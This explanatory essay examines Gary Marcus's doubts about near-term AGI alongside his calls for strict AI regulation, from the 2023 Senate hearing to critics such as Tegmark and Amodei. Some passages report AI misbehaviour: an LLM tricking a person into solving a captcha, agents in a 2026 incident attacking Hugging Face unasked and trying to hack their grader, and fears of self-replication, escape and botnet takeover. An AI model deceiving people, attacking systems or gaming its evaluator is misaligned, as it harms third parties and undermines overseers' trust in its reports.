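# Doubting near-term AGI while calling for urgent AI regulation

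## The 2023 Senate hearing and the question it raised

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, and some who think it is far off also want governments to regulate today's AI strictly and soon. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who has founded AI companies, expressed both views on 16 May 2023 in testimony to the United States Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The other two witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

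The hearing was mostly about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, which developers train to predict text. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, opened by playing a short speech written by ChatGPT and read by software that had cloned his voice from his floor speeches. He and several colleagues then said that Congress had waited too long to regulate social media and should not make the same mistake with AI. So the senators were already inclined to act early, and the witnesses spent more time on what kind of rules to write than on whether to write any.

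A person's timeline is their estimate of when AGI will arrive, ideally given as probabilities over a range of years rather than a single date. An AGI skeptic is someone who doubts that AGI will arrive soon, whatever their view on regulation. Marcus could therefore be a skeptic and still ask for a new federal agency.

### Marcus's two claims

AGI came up because Blumenthal asked about jobs. According to the official transcript (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024), Marcus replied that AGI would one day replace a large fraction of human labor but that "we're not that close" to it, despite the media hype. He thought that in 20 years people would laugh at the AI of 2023 because it was unreliable, couldn't plan and had limited reasoning. He then estimated when AGI would arrive, saying "maybe let's say it's 50 years."

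It would be unfair to treat that loose figure as a forecast. Marcus attached no probability to it and did not define AGI beyond its effect on work. A moment earlier, he had said that nobody knew whether the large loss of jobs would take 10 years or 100. When Blumenthal later asked how soon self-aware or self-improving systems might come, Marcus said he had no idea about self-awareness, and that systems could improve themselves much more than current ones did in two years or in 20. He was more confident that researchers had yet to invent some of the basic methods.

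In his opening statement, Marcus made his other claim, that the country faced a "perfect storm" of corporate irresponsibility, widespread deployment, a lack of adequate regulation and "inherent unreliability." The first three concern companies and governments rather than the technology. Marcus told Senator Cory Booker that Microsoft's conduct had turned him toward policy work that February. The company had released a chatbot known as Sydney and kept it on the market after it advised a journalist to get a divorce. Marcus would have withdrawn it, at least for a time.

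Marcus gave examples of harm already linked to unreliable AI. A chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a Washington Post article that did not exist. An open-source LLM seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide. Another system, open to millions of children, had coached a user who claimed to be a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents so that she could travel with a 31-year-old man. These cases show that such failures happen, but he gave no figures for how often.

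Marcus's list also included misuse, meaning harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. He expected outsiders to use the systems to sway elections, insiders to manipulate markets and criminals to create "counterfeit people." He used one image for both malfunctions and misuse, a bull in a china shop, powerful and hard to control. The two call for separate arguments, because a chatbot that invents a newspaper article has malfunctioned, while one that writes convincing propaganda on request has done what its user wanted.

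### One agency, two reasons

The most striking agreement of the day came when Senator Lindsey Graham raised licensing. He said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Licensing in this sense means that a developer may not build or release certain systems without a permit, which the government can revoke. Altman said that AI tools like his should need a license and that OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about an agency to issue it. Marcus, asked whether he too wanted an agency, answered "Absolutely."

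They gave their reasons only when Senator Mazie Hirono asked what a licensing scheme would be for. She had just pointed out that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without one. Altman agreed and said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today." He wanted it for the approach to AGI, which he thought governments should treat as seriously as other very powerful technologies. He gave no date for AGI, saying that it might take a long time and that he was not sure.

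Marcus, answering the same senator, talked about products already available to the public. He wanted developers to make a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its use) and let qualified outside scientists judge it, roughly as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines. His example was Auto-GPT, an open-source program that gave a language model access to the internet and source code. It had appeared within weeks of OpenAI releasing plugins for ChatGPT, and Marcus thought an outside body should have asked about its cybersecurity risks before its release.

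The two men would have had the same agency watch for different things. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computation that goes into a model, but that he would prefer one based on capabilities. Marcus repeatedly raised the number of users. He objected to releasing a system to about 100 million people without outside review, but would let companies try one on a million or even ten million, where problems might show up before they spread. A mediocre chatbot with 100 million users could therefore fall below Altman's threshold and still need Marcus's review, while the reverse would be true of a very powerful model that its developer kept in-house.

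The contrast is only partial, because one of the capabilities Altman suggested as a trigger for licensing was persuading people or manipulating their beliefs. (Another was helping to create novel biological agents.) He had already told Senator Josh Hawley that manipulation by models was among his greatest concerns for the next year's election. Marcus had put into the record an article, not yet peer reviewed, reporting that opinionated language models change their users' views. If that finding was right, Altman's licensing requirement might have applied to models already on the market.

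Marcus and Altman did not even mean quite the same thing by "license." In his written answers four weeks later, *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) asked for AI systems to be licensed and watermarked so that liability could be traced. That purpose does not depend on how close a system is to AGI. Altman's emphasis has since changed. In his Senate testimony of May 2025, he urged the country to keep doing what had worked, a position Fortune (2025) described as "worlds away" from his call for a licensing agency two years before.

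Montgomery opposed such an agency. IBM proposed what she called precision regulation, which would set rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, and the rules would be strictest for the uses that could harm people most. When Graham asked whether some tools should need a license, she said "some of them, potentially." She argued against a new agency because existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and she did not want to delay action on "real risks right now." Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Hirono objected that people can use the same tool to write a joke or commit election fraud, so it is hard to see how a regulator would sort such tools by use.

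Under questioning from Booker, Montgomery conceded that she could "absolutely" imagine a need for a nimble agency that monitored AI. When he asked whether Congress should work toward one, she returned to the idea of giving government the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI. But in an opinion article for The Hill after the hearing, Montgomery (2023) wrote that Congress should make smart use of the bodies it had and "not create something new from scratch."

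### What each witness would have done

Senator John Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it badly, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. He then asked them for two or three reforms in plain English. Marcus and Altman had theirs ready. Montgomery began with transparency, and Kennedy interrupted her several times ("Governance by whom?", "Which rules?") before she proposed anything specific enough to write into law.

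| Witness | Measures given to Kennedy |
|---|---|
| Montgomery | Disclosure of training data and of how a model performs; a definition of the highest-risk uses, with the option of banning some, as in the European Union's AI Act; impact assessments by companies, along with protection for training data |
| Marcus | A safety review before widespread release, on the FDA's model; a nimble agency that monitors systems before and after release and can recall them; research funding for AI that is more trustworthy and can reason about what it is doing |
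| Altman | An agency that licenses work above a certain scale of capability and can take the license away; safety standards built on tests for dangerous capabilities; audits by independent experts |

Kennedy's third assumption was about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Altman's measures addressed it most directly. They included testing whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Marcus asked for research on both short-term and long-term safety, but his safety review would have been useful even if nobody had worried about extinction.

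The subject otherwise got little time, and the discussion began with a misunderstanding. Blumenthal read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus, the skeptic, told the senators that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world," but did not say how.

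Toward the end, Marcus said the hearing had hardly touched on long-term risk. "I don't think that's where we are right now," he said, but he thought regulators would need to plan for it as machines began to do more in the world than hold conversations. Altman thought it right that most of the time had gone to current risks, but added that much more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away. The two men disagreed about timelines, but neither used this to attack the other's proposals.

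Altman's and Marcus's views on a pause were, if anything, the opposite of what their timelines would suggest. Hawley asked about an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. Marcus had signed it. Altman, who was trying to build AGI, disagreed with its framing and preferred tests and audits to a pause of fixed length, though he added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to within six months. Marcus explained that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally." He wanted to hold back mass deployment without a good safety case, and he had signed to shift effort toward trustworthy AI and away from larger versions of systems that people already knew to be unreliable.

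### The puzzle

Altman's position was consistent, since he expected much more powerful systems and wanted a licensing agency for them. Marcus could not make the same argument, because he told the senators that the technology was a long way from AGI. Yet he also told them that it threatened democracy and needed a Cabinet-level body to oversee it. No senator asked him why AI that is too weak to become AGI soon is dangerous enough to regulate at once, but it is a fair question.

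It can be a question of whether both claims can be true together. A critic might say that software that invents its sources and cannot plan is unlikely to undermine a democracy, and that Marcus has to choose between calling it incompetent and calling it dangerous.

Someone who accepts both claims may still disagree about priorities. If AGI is 50 years off, Congress may have time to learn what it is regulating before it writes the rules, and legislators have other issues to deal with. A person who worries mainly about extinction could instead ask why scarce political effort should go to chatbot errors when something much worse may be coming.

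People who want policy to guard against catastrophe from advanced AI, usually called safety advocates in this debate, may want the same agency as Marcus does. But a statute has to say which systems the agency covers, and Altman and Marcus agreed least on that. Each side's argument can also weaken the other's, since a legislator who hears that AGI is decades away may decide to wait, and one who hears constant warnings of danger may come to believe the hype that Marcus rejects. Rules can also end up serving the companies they regulate, and Altman, who asked for licensing at the hearing, was chief executive of one of the largest. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman said he feared it might slow American industry to China's advantage or burden small firms. Marcus agreed and added the risk of regulatory capture, in which the agency appears to act while its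 requirements keep out all but the largest companies.

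## Gary Marcus's case for regulating AI that he thinks is far from AGI

Marcus thinks that the faults which keep today's AI from becoming AGI also make it dangerous. He has argued for regulating it in essays, interviews and a book, usually a piece at a time. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. LLMs do well on material that resembles their training data and break down on material that does not, because they lack a dependable model of the world.
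2. So nobody can guarantee that what they write is true or that they will do as they are told.
3. Companies with commercial reasons to hurry are nevertheless giving them to very many people and connecting them to other software.
4. The harm they can do depends on how many people use them and what they can reach, rather than on how intelligent they are.
5. A company that profits from speed should not be the only judge of whether its product is safe for the public.

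The conclusion is that governments should require outside checks now, whenever AGI arrives.

Evidence could overturn any of the first four premises. The fifth is a value judgement about who should bear the burden of proof, though it also assumes that outsiders can judge these systems well enough to be useful.

### Why nobody can vouch for a language model

Marcus made this technical complaint before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, a 2021 Carnegie Council interview, he said that researchers were using massive databases as a proxy for getting machines to understand the world, and that the databases were not a very good proxy.

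His simplest example, which he described to Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, dates from 1998. He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. The networks could then copy some even numbers that weren't in the training data, but they failed systematically on odd ones. In binary, even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers end in 1, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place during training. Anyone who had grasped the rule "repeat what you see" could have copied the odd numbers too.

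Marcus concluded that such networks are good at filling gaps between examples but poor at going beyond them. The experiment alone is weak evidence about today's systems, which have many more layers than the networks of 1998. Marcus told Hoffmann that six Apple researchers had since found basically the same thing in newer models, which worked well on problems close to their training data but broke down on problems far from it.

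Marcus thinks LLMs lack a world model, an internal representation of things and how they behave that a system can use to reason about unfamiliar cases. He favors neurosymbolic AI, which would combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI programs.

The premise is strongest when Marcus grants that LLMs are good at many things. In September 2026, he wrote in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) that they are "often spectacularly correct" but at other times unpredictably and bafflingly wrong. Such a system could pass very hard tests and still fit his argument, as long as nobody can tell in advance which requests it will get wrong. He also told Hoffmann that generative AI does not work for formal reasoning. That claim is much easier to refute with new results, and the case for regulation does not depend on it.

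The second premise covers both what LLMs write and what they do. On truthfulness, Marcus discussed in Calcalist's *This is the teenage phase of AI* (2023) the false accusation against a law professor that he also described to the senators. He thought the error had arisen because the professor, Jonathan Turley, had once spoken to the Washington Post about a former student whose case involved a sexual scandal. This is a guess, since Marcus could see only what the chatbots wrote. Turley published a column denying the story, but when a Post reporter then asked Microsoft's Bing about it, Bing repeated the accusation and cited his denial as one of the sources supporting it.

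Marcus applies the same reasoning to conduct. A developer can tell an LLM not to lie or discriminate, but he thinks the model reproduces patterns in its data instead of following the principle. He put this most strongly in December 2025, when, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he said that "you can't really align them" (make them act in accordance with human intentions and values). His evidence was that LLMs hallucinate, or present invented statements as fact, even when told not to. He said that they also do harm when told not to, then corrected himself to "at least potentially."

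This evidence does not show that alignment is impossible. Besides giving a model written instructions, developers can change its training, filter its output or restrict what it can access, and these measures have some effect. Marcus said in Tech Policy Press' *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* that OpenAI had done a good job of adding guardrails to ChatGPT, though they weren't perfect. Control comes in degrees, so it is safer to read him as saying that nobody can align an LLM dependably.

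Even then, the lack of a guarantee is not enough to justify a special regime. Medicines aren't guaranteed either, but regulators approve them because trials show roughly how often and how badly they fail. If Marcus is right that LLMs fail unpredictably on unfamiliar material, regulators would learn less from trials of an LLM than from trials of a drug. That is a better reason for caution than the fact that chatbots make mistakes.

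### Companies in a hurry

The premise about deployment is the easiest to defend. According to the Calcalist interview, ChatGPT reached an audience of 100 million within three months, and by then developers were linking LLMs to other software. In Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the information apocalypse looms, expert says* (2023), Marcus complained that Silicon Valley companies were trying to connect a fundamentally unreliable technology to everything, including cars. He conceded in the same interview that most of the harms he had in mind had not yet occurred.

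Marcus's claim that companies hurry for commercial reasons is partly an inference about motive, which he supports by comparing how Microsoft handled two chatbots. In 2016 it released Tay, which users soon had repeating Nazi slogans, and he told Tech Policy Press that the company took it down within 12 hours. In 2023 Microsoft kept Sydney on the market even after the chatbot behaved badly. In between, ChatGPT had become wildly popular and, as he put it, "dollar signs started flashing." *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*, the published version of his Senate remarks, contrasts OpenAI's founding promise to work free of any need for financial return with its dependence on Microsoft seven years later. He added that competition in search with OpenAI and Microsoft was forcing Alphabet to rush out products and put less weight on safety.

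The premise holds because companies benefit from rushing releases and the people who may be harmed have no say in the timing. It does not depend on a general rule about companies, which two cases could not prove. Marcus told Marketplace that slowing down was obviously not in the companies' immediate interest, although all of them acknowledged a need for regulation.

### "AI risk ≠ AGI risk"

Marcus made his fullest argument that harm depends on reach in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. He wrote the piece in late March 2023, the week he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, and published it a day before the letter was due to become public. Hawley later raised the letter at the hearing. Marcus had also just drawn attention to neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's worries about losing control of machines that improve themselves. Readers wondered whether Marcus had changed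 his mind about AGI, and one colleague asked him whether the letter would create unjustified fears that AGI was imminent.

Marcus replied that his beliefs had not changed. He still agreed with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that LLMs were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and he did not see rapid self-improvement as an immediate possibility. In the near term, he worried about what he called MAI risk, for "Mediocre AI," meaning unreliable AI that is widely deployed, with many users and broad access to the world. His example was Adept, a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software.

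Marcus argued that people of ordinary intelligence have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history, and that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. He concluded that the critical variable is power, which in practice often means access. LLMs had posed few problems as a laboratory curiosity, but they could do more damage once criminals knew about them and developers had connected them to the outside world.

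A little arithmetic shows why this is persuasive. As a rough approximation:

expected harm = number of uses × rate of serious failures × average damage per failure

A chatbot does not have to be clever to fail seriously many times a day if enough people use it. Suppose 100 million people each have one conversation a day with a chatbot that fails seriously once in a million conversations. That makes 100 serious failures a day. If the developer makes the chatbot ten times safer and people use it ten times as much, there are still 100 a day.

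This is the weakest step in the argument, because intelligence affects all three factors in the same calculation, and not in the same direction. A more capable system may fail less often, but people will use it more and trust it with more important work, so each failure does more harm. Access also depends on intelligence, since investors would not have given Adept $350 million to connect language models to other software if they had thought the models useless. The example of an idiot with the nuclear codes makes this easy to miss because the idiot already has access, whereas in practice people usually grant access based on apparent competence.

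Two of Marcus's own examples depend on the AI system being good at something. He mentioned OpenAI's finding that an LLM had tricked a person into solving a captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and he quoted a Europol report on how LLMs could make phishing faster and more convincing. He also said that AI-assisted terrorism might lead to nuclear war or the deliberate spread of pathogens, but admitted that we have "no earthly idea" how likely any of this is. Marcus shows that an AI system need not be very intelligent to do serious harm, but he does not show that intelligence makes little difference or estimate how much harm to expect.

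The modest version is enough to support the conclusion. If mediocre AI can do serious harm once it has enough users or access, there is a reason to check it before AGI exists. But the modest version cannot support a rule based only on the number of users, because a very capable system with few users may be just as dangerous.

Marcus was concerned about both present and future risks. "The real issue is control," he wrote, and people who had little control over current AI should treat it as a dress rehearsal for systems that might be even harder to manage. When Dan Brickley, a Google researcher, asked where AI ranked among the world's dangers, Marcus called the ranking a red herring, because car accidents kill fewer people than cancer and nobody takes that as a reason to drop seatbelt laws. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to ignore AI, but it does not establish how much of its limited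 time a legislature should spend on the subject.

### One diagnosis, two conclusions

Marcus's view that LLMs lack a world model connects his skepticism about near-term AGI to his call for regulation. AGI would have to handle unfamiliar situations across nearly all intellectual work, which he thinks a system cannot do without a world model. He also thinks that without one, an LLM cannot check its statements against the facts or tell when an action would break an instruction.

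Marcus both doubted that AGI was near and called for AI regulation in his September 2025 New York Times essay, *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking*. He wrote it after OpenAI released GPT-5, which he thought fell well short of what had been promised. Developers had relied on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve as they grow and train on more data. Marcus called these hypotheses based on past trends, unlike physical laws such as gravity. He argued that LLMs were essentially statistical machines for reproducing text, so they would keep struggling with truth and reasoning, and making them larger would not produce AGI. When he announced the essay on his site, *Marcus on AI*, he wrote that scaling had not led to AGI, "let alone AI we could trust" (Marcus, 2025).

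However, a reader can accept either Marcus's forecast or his policy while rejecting the other. If developers reached AGI by building larger LLMs, Marcus would have been wrong about the route, but the result might still be erratic. If it were, his case for outside checks would be stronger than before, because people would give such a system far more to do. If developers instead made LLMs dependable without getting much closer to AGI, his timeline would hold up, but the case for strict review would be much weaker.

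Notes that Zuckerman published in *Govern or Be Governed* report Marcus's view, from a conference talk in October 2025, that AI needs world models and a hybrid design. He put AGI many years away because building these is much harder than feeding data to an LLM. Marcus wants research to supply these missing parts. If it succeeded, it would remove the cause of LLMs' unreliability, but it would also remove the obstacle to AGI and so shorten his own timeline. This gives a more practical meaning to the "dress rehearsal," a phrase he used again in December 2025, because any agency that learned to supervise LLMs would later have to supervise their more capable successors.

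### What has stayed the same since 2023

Marcus has kept doubting near-term AGI and calling for regulation through several rounds of new models. In slides from May 2023, he was already treating technical and political failure as parts of one problem. He described a bleak future in which the field got stuck on LLMs and never invented anything more reliable, while a few companies shut out their competitors with regulation they had devised themselves. In the good future, governments created a global AI agency in 2023 and new technology followed two years later.

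*Taming Silicon Valley*, his 2024 book, developed that idea at length. Hoffmann quotes his complaint in it that AI is not on the best path "either technically or morally." When Marcus discussed the book in Center for Humane Technology's *We Have to Get It Right* (2024), the interviewer asked him to defend his skepticism about generative AI and to say what society should do to get its rollout right. His Fortune commentary, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), was mostly about that skepticism. He wrote that investors had put roughly half a trillion dollars into the premise he doubted, and that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI.

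He still held that view in 2026. Futurism's *AI Expert Says It's Time to Stop Freaking Out* reported in April that he considered AGI a long way off and did not expect AI to cause mass unemployment soon. Twyman's *Is AI Already Conscious?* quotes another post, in which he attributed the damage from generative AI partly to a technical problem, the unreliability of LLMs, and partly to political and economic problems, including the lack of responsible regulation. In the September essay on a boycott, he warned readers not to misread him. He wrote that the trouble with current and near-future machines was that they were too unreliable and people were rapidly giving them too much power, not that they were "too smart".

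Marcus has also kept his main institutional demands. In a 2026 newsletter post, the opening of which appears in Reletter's *Marcus on AI*, he recalls that "preflight checks" like the FDA's came first on the list he gave the Senate. He was still asking for an AI agency that September. Later that month, in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) rejected the suggestion that lawsuits could replace regulation. Hawley had put a version of this idea to him in 2023, proposing that Congress simply let injured people sue. Marcus had answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that the law had gaps, for example on someone producing billions of pieces of misinformation. In 2026 he pointed to aviation, which has both liability and several levels of regulation.

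### From drug-style trials to a pause

His views on slowing down have changed more. In the Calcalist interview of May 2023, he proposed a ban on mass distribution until regulators could weigh a tool's risks against its benefits, as they do with a new drug, testing it on 100 people, then on 1,000, and so on. He said he would have worded the Future of Life Institute's letter differently and that it focused too much on long-term dangers, but he liked that it had made Congress pay attention.

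In January 2026 Marcus was still writing mostly about generative AI's disappointing results. In *Let's be honest, Generative AI isn't going all that well*, he said that people still could not trust LLMs, that the models added little measurable value and that scaling probably would not fix these problems. He called it a mistake to orient the economy and geopolitical policy around such shoddy technology. His warnings were graver by June, when he posted on X that it was not literally impossible to pause or slow down and that "tremendous harm" would eventually result if the leading laboratories kept refusing (Marcus, 2026). He added that essentially every such warning of his had come true. Calcalist had earlier credited him with correctly predicting a suicide linked to a chatbot and headlines about prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads). Those successes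 are fair to count, but they are little evidence of whether a much larger disaster is coming.

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance. Marcus (2026) opposed it in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He thought a permanent ban by the United States alone would leave the country behind, that the bill's approach to measuring such systems was naive given how hard they are to measure, and that it neglected current risks. He was open to a temporary pause, even one of several years. He recommended wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. This wording would allow developers to build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority,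 "with high assurance," that they could align and control those systems.

Unlike the review Marcus had described to the Senate, Aguirre's rule applies to development, before there are any users, and capability triggers it, much as Altman had wanted. Marcus said he liked the language for the question of a pause, which he kept separate from rules for more immediate risks. Still, he was now supporting a rule that treats intelligence as a source of danger, which fits the modest version of his 2023 argument better than the strong one.

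Six days later, in the boycott essay, Marcus himself called for a pause. He asked companies to stop building, "or at least deploying," what he called incorrigible AI, and to stop giving it access to the internet. AI safety researchers usually use "incorrigible" for a system that resists correction or shutdown, but Marcus applied it more broadly to any AI that people cannot trust or align. He still opposed a permanent ban and did not worry much about extinction, but he thought catastrophe was a real risk, whether from engineered pathogens, wars or attacks on infrastructure.

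A public statement by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, an AI company, that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence helped prompt the essay. The statement is odd evidence for Marcus to use, because he does not expect superintelligence soon and the admission does not show that today's models are out of control. Marcus allowed that some of the alarm might be marketing. The statement helps his argument mainly on trust, because a company that says it has no plan for aligning what it is trying to build weakens its own case for regulating itself.

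He also contrasted LLMs with older, deterministic AI, which gives the same output every time for the same input. No search engine, recommendation engine or route planner, he wrote, had ever unexpectedly hacked a website on its own. That is weak evidence that determinism makes software safe, because a deterministic program can be wrong every time, and nobody gives a route planner the means to hack a website. Three years earlier he had told Calcalist that AI had helped spread vaccine disinformation on social media, and that people had died as a result. Predictable software can evidently do great harm when enough people use it, as his argument about reach suggests.

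The call for a boycott reflects a change in whom Marcus expects to act, though he had already suggested in Zuckerman's notes that customers might refuse to use AI until companies dealt with problems such as hallucination. By September 2026 he had "lost faith" in the government. He recalled being optimistic when he testified, but Congress had put nothing substantial to a vote since, and he thought the White House was too close to OpenAI. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported on 5 October that Marcus considered both self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks insufficient.

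Marcus had not given up on public rules, and he called the boycott a last resort. At the end of October, in *Report from the Vatican*, Marcus (2026) endorsed Pope Leo XIV's call for shared standards, independent oversight and effective international institutions. In his own remarks there, he agreed with other speakers that AI's current path was untenable and that people were wrong to treat it as inevitable.

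The largest change is in the test he would set. Under the drug-style trials he proposed in 2023, a flawed LLM could pass if its benefits outweighed its harms, and he told the Senate that nobody yet knew whether they would. In October 2026, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) wrote that it was "not hard to make the argument" that generative AI had been a net detriment to society. He listed phishing, disinformation, fake pornography and a recent wave of hacking as harms, and acknowledged that friends had gotten a lot out of it, mainly for coding. This was his judgement, as he put no figures on the harms or the benefits.

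The pause he proposed in September sets a stricter condition, because it would last until developers could ensure reliability and trustworthiness. He says the industry has no real way to make LLMs reliable. If he is right, the pause would keep every LLM-based system off the market until someone fixed or replaced the technology.

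## Who disagrees, and on what grounds

Some of Marcus's critics think AGI may come soon and that rules aimed at chatbot errors would miss the worst dangers. Others distrust talk of AGI as much as he does, but were dismayed that so many researchers joined him in signing the pause letter. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect even powerful AI to spread slowly, and would rather strengthen society's defenses than license developers. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two of the best-known researchers in the field, agree with Marcus that today's methods won't produce AGI, and conclude that governments should leave research alone.

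### Rules are urgent because AGI may be near

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. In October 2023 he took part in one of the AI forums that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held for his colleagues. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (Tegmark, 2023) sorts AI by whether people can control it. Narrow systems do one task or work in one field. Controllable general-purpose systems handle many tasks and may equal the brightest people, or beat them in some fields. Uncontrollable systems, which Tegmark equates with superintelligence, would far exceed people at almost every cognitive task.

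Tegmark gave no date for AGI. He argued from what he took to be the leading companies' stated goal, superintelligence, and from their executives' admissions that it could cause mass death or extinction. He thought people could get nearly all the benefits they now expect from AI by improving and applying current systems, so superintelligence would add an enormous risk for little extra benefit. He blamed the race toward it on the pursuit of profit.

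He therefore wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. They would need an independent audit and a license before deploying highly capable general-purpose systems, or narrow systems for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. Regulators would not license the development of uncontrollable AI until they could be "absolutely certain" of keeping it in check. Companies would also have to register large training runs and large purchases or leases of computing hardware, so the government would know who was building what.

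Much of this resembles Marcus's proposal, down to the comparison with the FDA. But Tegmark wanted some checks before training begins, which makes sense if the danger is a system that its own developer cannot control. He also answered senators who feared that rules would hold the industry back. The United States, he said, authorized no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. He thought proper oversight could probably have prevented the accident, because engineers at the company behind the faulty mechanism had already found the design flaw and failed to warn customers.

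Tegmark wrote that people "by definition" cannot understand or control systems so far beyond them. He should argue for this claim rather than define it as true, because safety researchers are still trying to find out whether it is. His licensing rule doesn't need the definition, because it requires the developer to prove control however intelligent the system is. The rule would even allow AGI if the developer could meet that test.

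Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, later came to believe that AI development should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, just as experiments on bacteria would reveal little about human psychology. Two developments had changed his mind by September 2026.

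One was that AI, he wrote, had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident that July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating their performance.

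This incident shows why Amodei thinks present harms understate the case for rules. Nobody was hurt and the attack did little damage, so a regulator who counted only the damage would rank it below many of the chatbot failures on Marcus's list. Amodei focused instead on how the agents behaved. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that agents will become more capable without behaving better. It will be wrong if safeguards improve quickly enough, and Amodei wants to slow down to give them time to improve.

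Under Amodei's three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, then coordinate within democracies on safety standards and the pace of progress, while governments sought agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei doubts that legislatures will act quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who takes a full day to say hello. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as urging companies to agree on voluntary standards while legislators work.

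By November, Amodei (2026) had outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a managed pace for the most advanced AI. He still rejected a complete pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI can be built safely. He also values powerful AI more than Tegmark does. In his September essay, he hoped it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

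Outsiders have trouble checking the claim about speed. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an assessment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in the past year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic had commissioned the report, redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public. Even if the estimates are right, a doubled pace is better evidence for Amodei's statement that progress has sped up than for his fear that it could outrun human control.

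Some safety advocates think Dario Amodei is too relaxed about the risks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz also objected that Anthropic encourages other companies to race toward superintelligence by racing toward it itself.

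### Present harms deserve the rules

The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others. They rejected the letter in a reply that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published three days after the letter came out.

They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks to help people identify synthetic media. But they objected that the letter focused on imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to build their products, synthetic text and images were reproducing prejudice and polluting the supply of information, and a few people were gaining power at everyone else's expense.

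They also thought the language of digital minds was harmful in itself. If people believe there is someone behind a chatbot's words, they will trust the words more than they should, and they may blame the machine for decisions that a company made. The reply therefore called for holding companies accountable by requiring them to disclose their training data and model architectures, make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and answer for what their products produce. The people most affected, including artists, gig workers and the workers who filter disturbing output, should have a say in the rules. They thought a pause of any length was the wrong remedy, because proposing one assumed that models would inevitably keep getting larger and that society could choose only how fast.

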